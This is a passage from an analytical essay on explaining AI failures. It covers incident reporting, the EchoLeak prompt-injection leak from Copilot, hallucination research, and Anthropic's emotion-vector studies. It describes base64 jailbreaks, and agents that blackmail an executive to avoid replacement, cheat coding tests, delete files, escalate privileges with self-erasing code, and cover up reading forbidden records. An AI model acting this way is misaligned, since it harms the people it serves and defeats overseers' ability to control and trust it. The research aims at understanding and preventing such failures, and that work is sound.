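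- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the *scaffolding*, the ordinary code that assembles prompts and connects a model to its tools. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion. A task may be vague, a tool may fail or give the agent too much power, or a web page may contain malicious text.
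- **Cognitive errors** are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code and duplicate it, or misunderstand subscriptions and never bill customers a second time. It might choose to build a risky form for card numbers when a safer one was available, or fail to add code for handling errors.

Practice-based explanations usually cite system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, and say that they imply no human-like mental state, although the term sounds like a claim about the agent's mind. This resembles de Winter's defence of situation awareness, so Dekker's objection may apply here too.

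Part of the criticism of "human error" in accident reports also applies to AI incident reports. Readers will take "the agent misunderstood the request" literally, even if the report defines "misunderstood" differently. The agent won't be prosecuted, but this wording can still draw attention away from a company that gave the agent access to all the company's files.

Explanations of this kind can also be circular. Some models comply with harmful requests written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, though they would refuse the same requests in plain English. Ezell and colleagues class this as a failure of understanding, because the model does not recognise the request as malicious. If the only evidence for that is the compliance, the label explains nothing. The label may also be wrong, since a model that gives a relevant answer must have decoded the request in some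 sense. The fault could be that its training in refusing harmful requests didn't extend to encoded ones.

The definition also does not quite fit the categories. An agent that overlooks a warning and an agent that reads the warning and disregards it may produce the same output. If cognitive errors were only flaws in the output, the output would be enough to tell which error had occurred. Ezell and colleagues describe the categories better elsewhere, when they say that the categories suggest hypotheses. "Understanding failure" is then a guess about how the output came about, and investigators have to test it.

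Guessing that an agent made a cognitive error is less dangerous than saying that a pilot "lost situation awareness". Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the last step in a causal chain that starts with system and contextual factors, so naming one does not end the investigation. Investigators can also rerun the agent, which they cannot do with a pilot who has died. They can check whether it overlooks the same warning when nothing goes wrong, and whether it behaves differently when the warning is more prominent.

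### The EchoLeak case

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. Researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker could get Copilot to reveal private information by sending the user an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after the researchers reported it.

The public record supports a partial explanation. The attacker's email was a contextual factor. The system factors were that Copilot's scaffolding didn't catch the malicious text coming in or the confidential information going out. Ezell and colleagues don't determine which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the planted instructions from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

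Before choosing between these, investigators should read the exact text the model received. If the scaffolding had joined the email and the user's request without marking the boundary between them, the model might have had no way to tell them apart. In Billings's terms, the attainable awareness would have been too low, and the scaffolding would need to be fixed.

If the text did mark the source of each passage, the two hypotheses lead to different predictions. The table covers only whether the model could tell that the instructions came from the email, which is easier to test than whether it recognised them as malicious.

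| Test | Prediction if the model mistook the instructions for the user's | Prediction if it knew the source and complied |
|---|---|---|
| Read its written reasoning | It treats the instructions as the user's wishes | It mentions that they came from an email |
| Ask it who gave each instruction | It names the user | It names the sender of the email |
| Tell it never to obey instructions in emails | Compliance changes little | Compliance may fall sharply |
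| Alter its activations so that it treats the passage as outside material | Compliance falls | Compliance changes little |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output. Asking about the source may draw the model's attention to something it had ignored when it complied. The rule against obeying emails might make the model more cautious about everything, so investigators should check that it still carries out the same request when the user makes it. Even if it does, this would show that the model can tell the sources apart, but would not prove that it did so during the attack.

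Altering the activations comes closest to testing the cause, because the two hypotheses predict opposite results. Investigators would need access to the model's internals. They would also need to have already found a pattern that marks text as coming from outside, and to have checked it on harmless emails.

In this case, knowing what the model represented would help developers choose a repair. If the model confused the sources, they could mark outside text more clearly or train the model to track where each passage came from. If it represented the source correctly but still followed the instructions in the text, clearer marking would help little, and developers would need to train it to give users' instructions priority over text that its tools bring in.

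Other repairs would work whichever hypothesis is true. Microsoft could filter incoming email, prevent Copilot from sending information to untrusted addresses, or deny it access to confidential files while it processes messages from strangers. With private data at risk, it would make sense to make these changes first and investigate the model's representations afterwards. The changes would not protect another product that used the same model without these safeguards.

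### What incident reports have to contain

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. Under the code's third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, signatories commit to reporting the chain of events that led to an incident, as far as they can reconstruct it, along with a *root cause analysis*. The analysis must describe, as far as possible, the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, the EU had not yet explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

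The quoted wording allows both kinds of explanation, because a missing document and an internal state that misrepresents the airline's refund policy are both factors that contribute to an output. It would also allow a company to write "the model misunderstood" and explain no further, as some accident investigators did after concluding that someone had lost awareness. A regulator could prevent this by requiring evidence other than the incident itself for any claim about the model's understanding.

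The phrase "root cause" also suggests that an accident has only one cause. Woods and colleagues hold that accidents develop when several failures coincide, some of which have long gone unnoticed. In EchoLeak, a better filter, a more discriminating model or tighter limits on what Copilot could send might each have prevented the leak. The weakness an investigator calls the root cause may depend on who can fix it.

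Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain enough information to choose between such explanations, because they draw on news reports and voluntary submissions. One of them lists "distributional bias" as the cause of a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities, which gives little indication of whether the fault lay in the training text or in the instructions given to human raters. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact version of the system, a description of its tools, and activity logs with sensitive details removed. Developers should keep the full prompts, outputs and written reasoning for investigators who ask for them.

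Keeping these records for long enough may be difficult. In 2025, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing by default. If the airline had such an agreement and kept no logs of its own, its engineers could not establish whether the refund policy had been in the prompt, let alone what the assistant had represented.

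## False answers: what the model represents, or what it was rewarded for

Suppose the airline did keep its logs, and they show that the refund policy was missing from the prompt. The missing policy explains why the assistant couldn't give the correct answer, but not why it invented a rule instead of admitting that it didn't know. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. Some explain them by tracing what happens inside a model as it answers. Others explain them by what training and testing reward, which they can study without looking inside any particular model.

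### Familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. As a plain text predictor, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". No well-known athlete has that name, but in ordinary text such a sentence usually continues with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

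To find out what made the difference, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable stand-in for the model out of *features*. These are components that often respond to something people can label, such as a city or a type of request. They traced which features contributed to the apology. One group, which they labelled "can't answer", seems to be active by default in chats, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

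They tested this by altering activations in the original model. When they activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can also produce a false answer without any interference. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not help write. Several features for known people and known answers were weakly active in this case. When the team strongly inhibited them, Haiku declined to answer.

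*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) had already reported similar directions for known and unknown names. Steering along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about the known ones or invent details about the unknown ones.

Lindsey and colleagues have good evidence that these features influence whether Haiku answers, but other parts of the model must contribute too. They had to push the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. They say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

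### Familiar, or known?

This explanation doesn't require Haiku to believe that Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper. If the model misrepresented anything, it was how much it knew, and even that is uncertain. The features might represent that Karpathy's name is familiar, which was true, or that the model can answer the question, which was false.

On the familiarity reading, the state was accurate but the model misused it. The state's history gives this reading some support. Ferrando et al. found their directions with tools trained on a base model, before any chat training, yet the same directions affected refusals in the chat model. The state therefore seems to have existed before it had any role in refusals. But chat training may have given it a new function, since that training plausibly favoured suppressing refusals only where the model had an answer. Judged by that function, the state itself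 was wrong in the Karpathy case.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post reporting a small replication, hints at how specific such contents can be. Boosting features specific to Michael Jordan when the prompt named Michael Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, making it the top answer. Boosting general known-answer features in Haiku had produced random sports. This difference is consistent with some features representing Jordan and others representing only that an answer is available, though the comparison is loose because the models differ.

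The airline's engineers could look for a similar mechanism without examining their model's internals, by replacing the airline's name in the prompt with an invented one and asking about refunds again. If the assistant then answered more often that it didn't know, familiarity with the real name would be a likely cause of the false promise.

### The search for a representation of truth

Familiar-name features help explain whether a model answers, but not whether it represents a particular statement as true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes also did fairly well on subjects left out of their training, which suggested that the probes had detected a general representation of truth.

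In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested them on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on the negated facts, where guessing would have given about 50. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have got about 18 per cent, because it would be right about a negation whenever it was wrong about the original. The probes had evidently picked up something about negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting a property that coincides with truth in the training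 sentences.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation for the failure. It describes two directions in the activations. Along a general direction *g*, true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain "not". Along a second direction *h*, the difference reverses in negated sentences. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

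*a* = *m* + τ*g* + τ*ph*,

where *m* is an average for the type of sentence. Suppose that a probe has learned only from affirmative sentences and so points along *g* + *h*. In negated sentences, the difference between true and false lies along *g* − *h*, and what the probe picks up of it is proportional to

(*g* + *h*) · (*g* − *h*) = |*g*|² − |*h*|².

If *h* is longer than *g*, this is negative, and the probe marks true negations as false. *Truth is Universal* reports that using both directions gives 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements in several models.

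The balance between the two directions changes across a model's layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified negated sentences almost perfectly backwards. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variance connected with truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction explained more in later layers. So the pair of directions appears to be a stage in the computation, and a probe at the wrong layer will give misleading results.

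Truth directions also depend on the task. The Paris probe worked on pairs of facts but largely failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on those counting statements did much better, so the information was present in a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the direction may vary less between tasks in larger models.

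*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes published by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with a classifier trained on the words alone, to check whether the probes were responding to wording. Probes trained on number comparisons scored 97 per cent on Spanish–English translations and the words-only classifier scored 49 per cent, so wording cannot explain that success. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified just 7 per cent of "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model, and 55 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter one.

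### Truth, roles and hidden beliefs

Explaining a false answer as a false belief requires an internal state that tracks what the model accepts, even when that is untrue. *Social Priors* (2026) provides some evidence of such a state. The study trained versions of Qwen3-32B, each to accept one of four rival descriptions of the world. It then scored claims with a general truth direction fitted to the original model. For all 12 targets where the test was possible, negating a claim the model had learned to accept lowered the score, and negating a claim it rejected raised it.

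Role-play makes such results harder to interpret. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) draws on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes tested failed to separate correct from incorrect answers, particularly when the same character had given both. An airline's assistant also plays a role, so either a low or a high truth score for its refund promise would be hard to interpret.

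In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements, and confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. An AI judge that read the reasoning reached 82 per cent balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up in the reasoning.

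It is also unclear how much models use the information that the probes read. Mendozza and Søgaard's tests, described earlier, suggested that large models use it heavily. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark could change whether a model treated a statement as true by intervening on its activations, but also cite Goldstein and Levinstein's view that the evidence on use is unclear. A model may use such a state when judging a statement it is given but not when writing its own reply. Poulis and colleagues, who did not study outputs themselves, cite a 2023 study in which probes and answers disagreed, with the probes often better calibrated when the model was uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the familiar-name features help cause invented answers, because inhibiting them turned one such answer into a refusal.

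### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation begins with the text a model learns from. Imagine a collector who finds that a fifth of the butterflies in her net belong to species she has caught only once. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she has never caught is then also about a fifth, according to an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Likewise, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about a fifth of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthday the text never gave. No pattern would let a model work those out. A model that imitates the text will still produce dates for such people,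 and nearly all of them will be wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. For birthdays, *E* is 364. With *s* = 0.20, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With only 10,000 examples, the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative.

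The proof assumes error-free training text and doesn't depend on how the model works inside. It covers base models, before chat training. It doesn't show that false answers are unavoidable, since a program could look up answers to a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can match the truth on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that models can abstain, so the disagreement is largely about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

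### Why guessing pays

Chat training could teach models to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or for "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by abstaining.

Suppose two models each reliably answer 700 out of 1,000 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 300 and scores 70 per cent. The other guesses, gets a fifth of them right, and ranks higher with 76 per cent, despite giving 240 false answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know" responses.

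They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A model with confidence *c* then expects

*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 20% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
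| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the example would score 760 − 240 = 520 points and the more modest model 700.

Human ratings, as well as benchmarks, can create this incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that training on their ratings therefore rewards making up a plausible answer over admitting ignorance.

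This account of what the scoring rewards is convincing, but it is weaker evidence of what the scoring causes. Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare their false answers. They do reprint a comparison in which GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. This suggests that something in the later training did harm, but it doesn't show that the scoring was the cause.

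### False answers as storytelling

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, say that models give false answers because they mirror people, who often fill in missing details with a consistent story. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for a false memory produced without intent to deceive, to "hallucination", which suggests that a model perceives things. They call the tendency a "narrative impulse", which sounds like an inner state, but one can also describe it as a practice. Much human writing tells stories, and a model trained on it continues them, as Wallis supposes it continues customer-service exchanges.

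To test the idea, they trained a classifier to score how much a text resembles a story, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of dialogue.

| Collection | Who wrote the replies labelled false | Average score, false replies | Average score, true replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

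False replies score as more story-like in all three collections, but the gap shrinks to about a tenth of a standard deviation in the only collection where a model wrote all the false replies. The results are therefore better evidence about people's inaccurate replies than about language models. More story-like replies were also more coherent, but the regression explained well under 1 per cent of the variation in coherence.

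Storytelling might still explain why an invented refund rule comes with a plausible period and a reassuring tone. It explains less about the birthday answers, because DeepSeek-V3 invented only a day and a month, which are too little to tell a story.

### Why this answer, and why such answers at all

Kalai and colleagues explain why models produce false answers at some rate, but they don't try to explain why Haiku invented a paper for Karpathy and not for Batson. Lindsey and colleagues explain that difference, and they attribute the general tendency to training, which gives models an incentive to guess plausible continuations. In Dretske's terms, recognising Karpathy's name was the triggering cause of the false answer, and training was the structuring cause, because it explains why a familiar name has this effect. The two explanations are compatible, and neither could replace the other.

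The two explanations come closer to competing when they predict which questions a model will answer falsely. If guessing is always rewarded, Haiku should have guessed Batkin's sport as well. Anthropic had trained it not to, which explains the refusal without referring to internal content but doesn't predict where that training will fail. Researchers could test this by asking chat models equally obscure questions about famous and little-known people. If familiarity suppresses refusals, models should invent answers more often about the famous people, whereas the rates should be about equal if only the rarity of the fact matters.

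Guessing and holding a false belief are also competing explanations for a model's wrong answer. Three different birthdays in three attempts suggest guessing. A popular misconception absorbed from training text should produce the same wrong answer each time, which a false belief explains better. If the airline's assistant says 14 days, then 30, then 60, the engineers can stop looking for a represented 30-day rule. An answer of 30 days every time would be less conclusive, because a model that is guessing can also strongly favour one answer.

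The account based on scoring still relies on some inner states. To follow an instruction to answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident, a model needs something inside it that varies with its chance of being right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models have such a signal, at least for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The familiar-name features look like a crude version of it, since they respond more reliably to the name than to whether the model has the particular fact.

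### What each explanation suggests fixing

A developer who accepts the familiar-name explanation could suppress the known-answer features while the assistant runs. This worked on the Karpathy question, but this kind of steering can also make a model refuse questions it could answer, such as one about a baggage allowance stated in its prompt. The explanation is probably more useful for choosing training examples. If refusals fail mainly for familiar names, developers should train on obscure questions about famous people and companies, not just more questions about unfamiliar ones. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this approach.

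Truth probes could be used to build a monitor that blocks false replies before the customer sees them. But Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe. Even a perfect lie detector would be of limited use to the airline, because an assistant that has never encountered the refund policy has no information with which to represent its guess as false.

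Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and state the confidence threshold in each question, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while leaderboards reward guessing. They offer no experiment showing that their proposal reduces false answers. In their birthday example, DeepSeek-V3 answered falsely despite an instruction to respond only if it knew, which suggests that wording alone isn't enough. Developers would probably also have to apply the penalty in training.

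Giving models access to documents has better support. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they note that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Access to the airline's policy document should stop the assistant from inventing a refund period, but the assistant could still guess if a customer asks about a case the policy doesn't cover, such as a flight diverted to another city.

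For those cases, the airline could penalise wrong answers in its own tests. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical for a general benchmark to match penalties to real harms, because the harms differ between uses, but a single company can estimate its own. If a false promise costs the airline nine times what a correct answer saves, and passing the question to staff costs nothing extra, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

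## Blackmail and cheating by AI agents: an inner state or the situation

AI agents can send emails, run code and delete files, so they can do harm through actions as well as false statements. In one test, an email assistant whose company is about to replace it threatens to expose an executive's affair. In another, a coding agent that cannot meet a requirement writes a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Desperation could explain both failures. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an internal state in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seems to fit this description, and strengthening it made both failures more common. The cosmologist Hiranya Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, argues that the state may instead represent the kind of situation the model is in.

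### Directions for 171 emotions

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each emotion, about 1,000 per emotion according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and identified the direction characteristic of each emotion, which they call an *emotion vector*. Researchers can use these vectors for both probing and steering.

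A vector computed from stories about fear might only detect words such as "terrified". The team first ran the vectors over a large and varied collection of documents and found that each was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion, but such passages often contain emotional words too. The team then tested prompts in which a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the dose rose from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector less active. Only the number changed between prompts, so the vectors were responding to what it meant for the user. The result is equally consistent with the "afraid" vector representing danger rather than fear.

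The team also gave the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to choose the one that more strongly activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Adding one of those vectors while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

These states track whichever emotion matters most to the current text, rather than persisting as moods. When the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions. An active "desperate" vector therefore does not show whose desperation the model is representing. Anthropic takes no position on whether the model feels anything. It uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts. The vectors originate in the first stage of training, when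 the model learns to predict human text. Some grasp of anger helps it predict what an angry customer will write.

### Seven minutes to decide

In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from incoming emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios, but the released version rarely does.

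The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read emails in which the officer begged a colleague to keep quiet, so the vector was then tracking the officer's desperation. It next became active during the model's own reasoning, and spiked as the model noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. It fell once the model returned to ordinary emails.

The spike could have accompanied the decision without causing it, so the team steered the model. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." This is better evidence than Walsh and Barkett obtained for their direction, because steering either way along it raised the average bet.

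Other vectors also had effects that match the emotions they are named after. Reducing "nervous" raised the rate of blackmail, as if it removed a hesitation. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" also raised the rate, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. This is perhaps the best evidence that the vector is related to anger, because people in a rage sometimes wreck their own plans, while a vector that merely made misconduct more likely should have kept increasing blackmail. The evidence would be stronger if someone had predicted the result in advance.

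### Cheating in a composed tone

The coding tasks had requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a very short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and submitted a function that passed the tests but would not work for lists in general. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell when the tests passed.

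Across a set of such tasks, adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm" increased cheating, while adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" also made the model's text agitated, with outputs such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning was methodical and contained no emotional wording. An investigator who read only that text would have found no sign of the state that made cheating more likely.

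Anthropic suggests monitoring such vectors as an early warning of misconduct. It also defends describing the model as "desperate", arguing that the word refers to "a specific, measurable pattern of neural activity" with demonstrable effects on behaviour. The Decoder reports that critics on social media accused the company of equating technical functions with human experience. Anthropic's argument shows that the word refers to something in the model, but it does not show that "desperate" is the right word, because the pattern would be just as specific and measurable under another name.

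### Desperation or a dead end

Peiris proposes that the model's internal states represent features of its situation, such as how tight the constraints are, how many actions remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether the consequences can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from stories about desperate characters will partly reflect the fact that those characters are running out of options. On this reading, the model cheats because it continues a pattern common in human writing, in which someone with no options left resorts to extreme measures.

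The idea resembles Wallis's proposal that language models continue familiar practices, but Peiris holds that the model represents the situation internally. Both readings of the vector are therefore representational explanations, though they disagree about what the vector represents.

Some geometry shows why steering does not settle the disagreement. Let *d* be the "desperate" direction and *s* a direction that represents having no legitimate way forward, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. If researchers add α*d* to the activations, the amount of *s* in them changes by

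α(*d* · *s*) = α cos θ.

If cos θ is 0.5, adding two units of "desperation" also adds one unit of "no way forward". The extra cheating could be due entirely to *s*, in which case the steering would not be an intervention in Woodward's sense.

By the same equation, steering along *s* would also add some of *d*. To separate their effects, researchers would first have to find *s* without using emotional stories, for instance by comparing tasks that have a legitimate solution with similar tasks that have none. They could then steer along the part of *d* that contains no *s*, which is *d* − (*d* · *s*)*s*. If cheating still rose, desperation would have an effect of its own. If it rose only when they steered along *s*, Peiris would be right about this case.

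Peiris also points out that the 171 emotion vectors can detect a state only if it lies at least partly along one of them. A model's activations typically have thousands of dimensions, so a state could be at right angles to all 171 and go undetected.

### Evidence from Claude Mythos Preview

Peiris takes her evidence mainly from the *system card*, or safety report, that Anthropic published in April 2026 for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It covers destructive actions, failed tasks and cover-ups. Most of the experiments used earlier versions of the model.

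The destructive actions included deleting files without permission and overwriting another developer's work. Researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action and let the model continue. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while adding "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effect, as did vectors for character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Peiris argues that because paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is not, their shared effect is easier to explain if both vectors put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. She also sees a tension between this result and the coding tasks, where an unpleasant emotion seemed to promote misconduct.

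The tension is weaker than Peiris suggests, because unpleasant emotions can have different effects. In the blackmail experiment, adding "desperate" made misconduct more common, but so did removing "nervous". Peiris anticipates this reply and objects that appealing to a different emotion each time makes the hypothesis hard to falsify. That is fair, but her own hypothesis is also hard to falsify unless someone specifies in advance which situation the model represents and what usually follows from it. Under either hypothesis, developers should be wary of adding calm everywhere, since "calm" reduced cheating in one model and "peaceful" increased destruction in another.

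Peiris's second set of evidence comes from tasks the model could not complete. In one, Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The "desperate" vector rose while the model wrote that it was stuck, then fell when the model settled for a trivial special case. The model went over this approach 56 times, and the vector spiked again when the model briefly doubted it. Finally, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof. She thinks satisfaction with a wrong answer is odd if the vectors track emotions but expected if they track whether the model has found a way to finish. But people are often satisfied with wrong proofs because they don't know the proofs are wrong, and they also feel relief at finding a way out they shouldn't take.

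She likewise argues that if desperation caused the cheating in the coding tasks, the text should have sounded desperate rather than composed. But a desperate person can keep a level tone, and so could a system modelled on people. These trajectories seem to fit both readings about equally well.

The cover-ups support Peiris's view more. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. In the other, it had instructions not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search showed it the answer anyway. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic says it has not seen such cover-ups in the final version of the model.

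Researchers also studied these episodes with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features, and an *activation verbaliser*, a language model trained to describe activations in words, though it can invent details. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-ups. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search, which suggests that it first saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared. Researchers could not have told from the query alone whether the model was deliberately searching for the answer.

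### The tests Peiris proposes

The system card does not report emotion vectors for the cover-ups or sparse autoencoder features for the failed tasks. Peiris proposes using both tools on the same episodes. The two readings predict different outcomes for this test, and Peiris thinks Anthropic may already have some of the results.

| Measurement | If functional emotions drive the behaviour | If the represented situation drives it |
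|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors during a cover-up | Recognisable emotions vary with the concealment features | Emotion vectors stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active |
| Emotion vectors as the model moves from building the planted code to hiding it | They remain active in both phases | They are active during the building and go flat during the hiding |
| Order of events in failed tasks | "Desperate" rises before the features for cheating | The features for cheating become active first, or at the same time |

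The first test matters most for safety because, if the activation of emotion vectors does not change during cover-ups, a monitor based on them would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. But that result would not show that "desperate" is the wrong name for the vector in the blackmail case. People conceal things coldly as well as in a panic, so emotions could drive some misconduct and not the rest.

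Peiris also wants researchers to measure how closely the concealment features align with the emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". The ten emotion vectors closest to it were all unpleasant and intense. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space of, for example, 5,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 1/√5000 ≈ 0.014, so the overlap is probably not due to chance. But no single emotion accounts for more than about 0.13² ≈ 1.7 per cent of the feature's squared length. All 171 together might account for more, but the feature seems to be mostly something other than these emotions.

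Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that its internal states indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. This gives reason to study internal states alongside misconduct. It also supports the view, common to both readings, that the model represents something about what it is doing.

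### Preventing the same act in opposite ways

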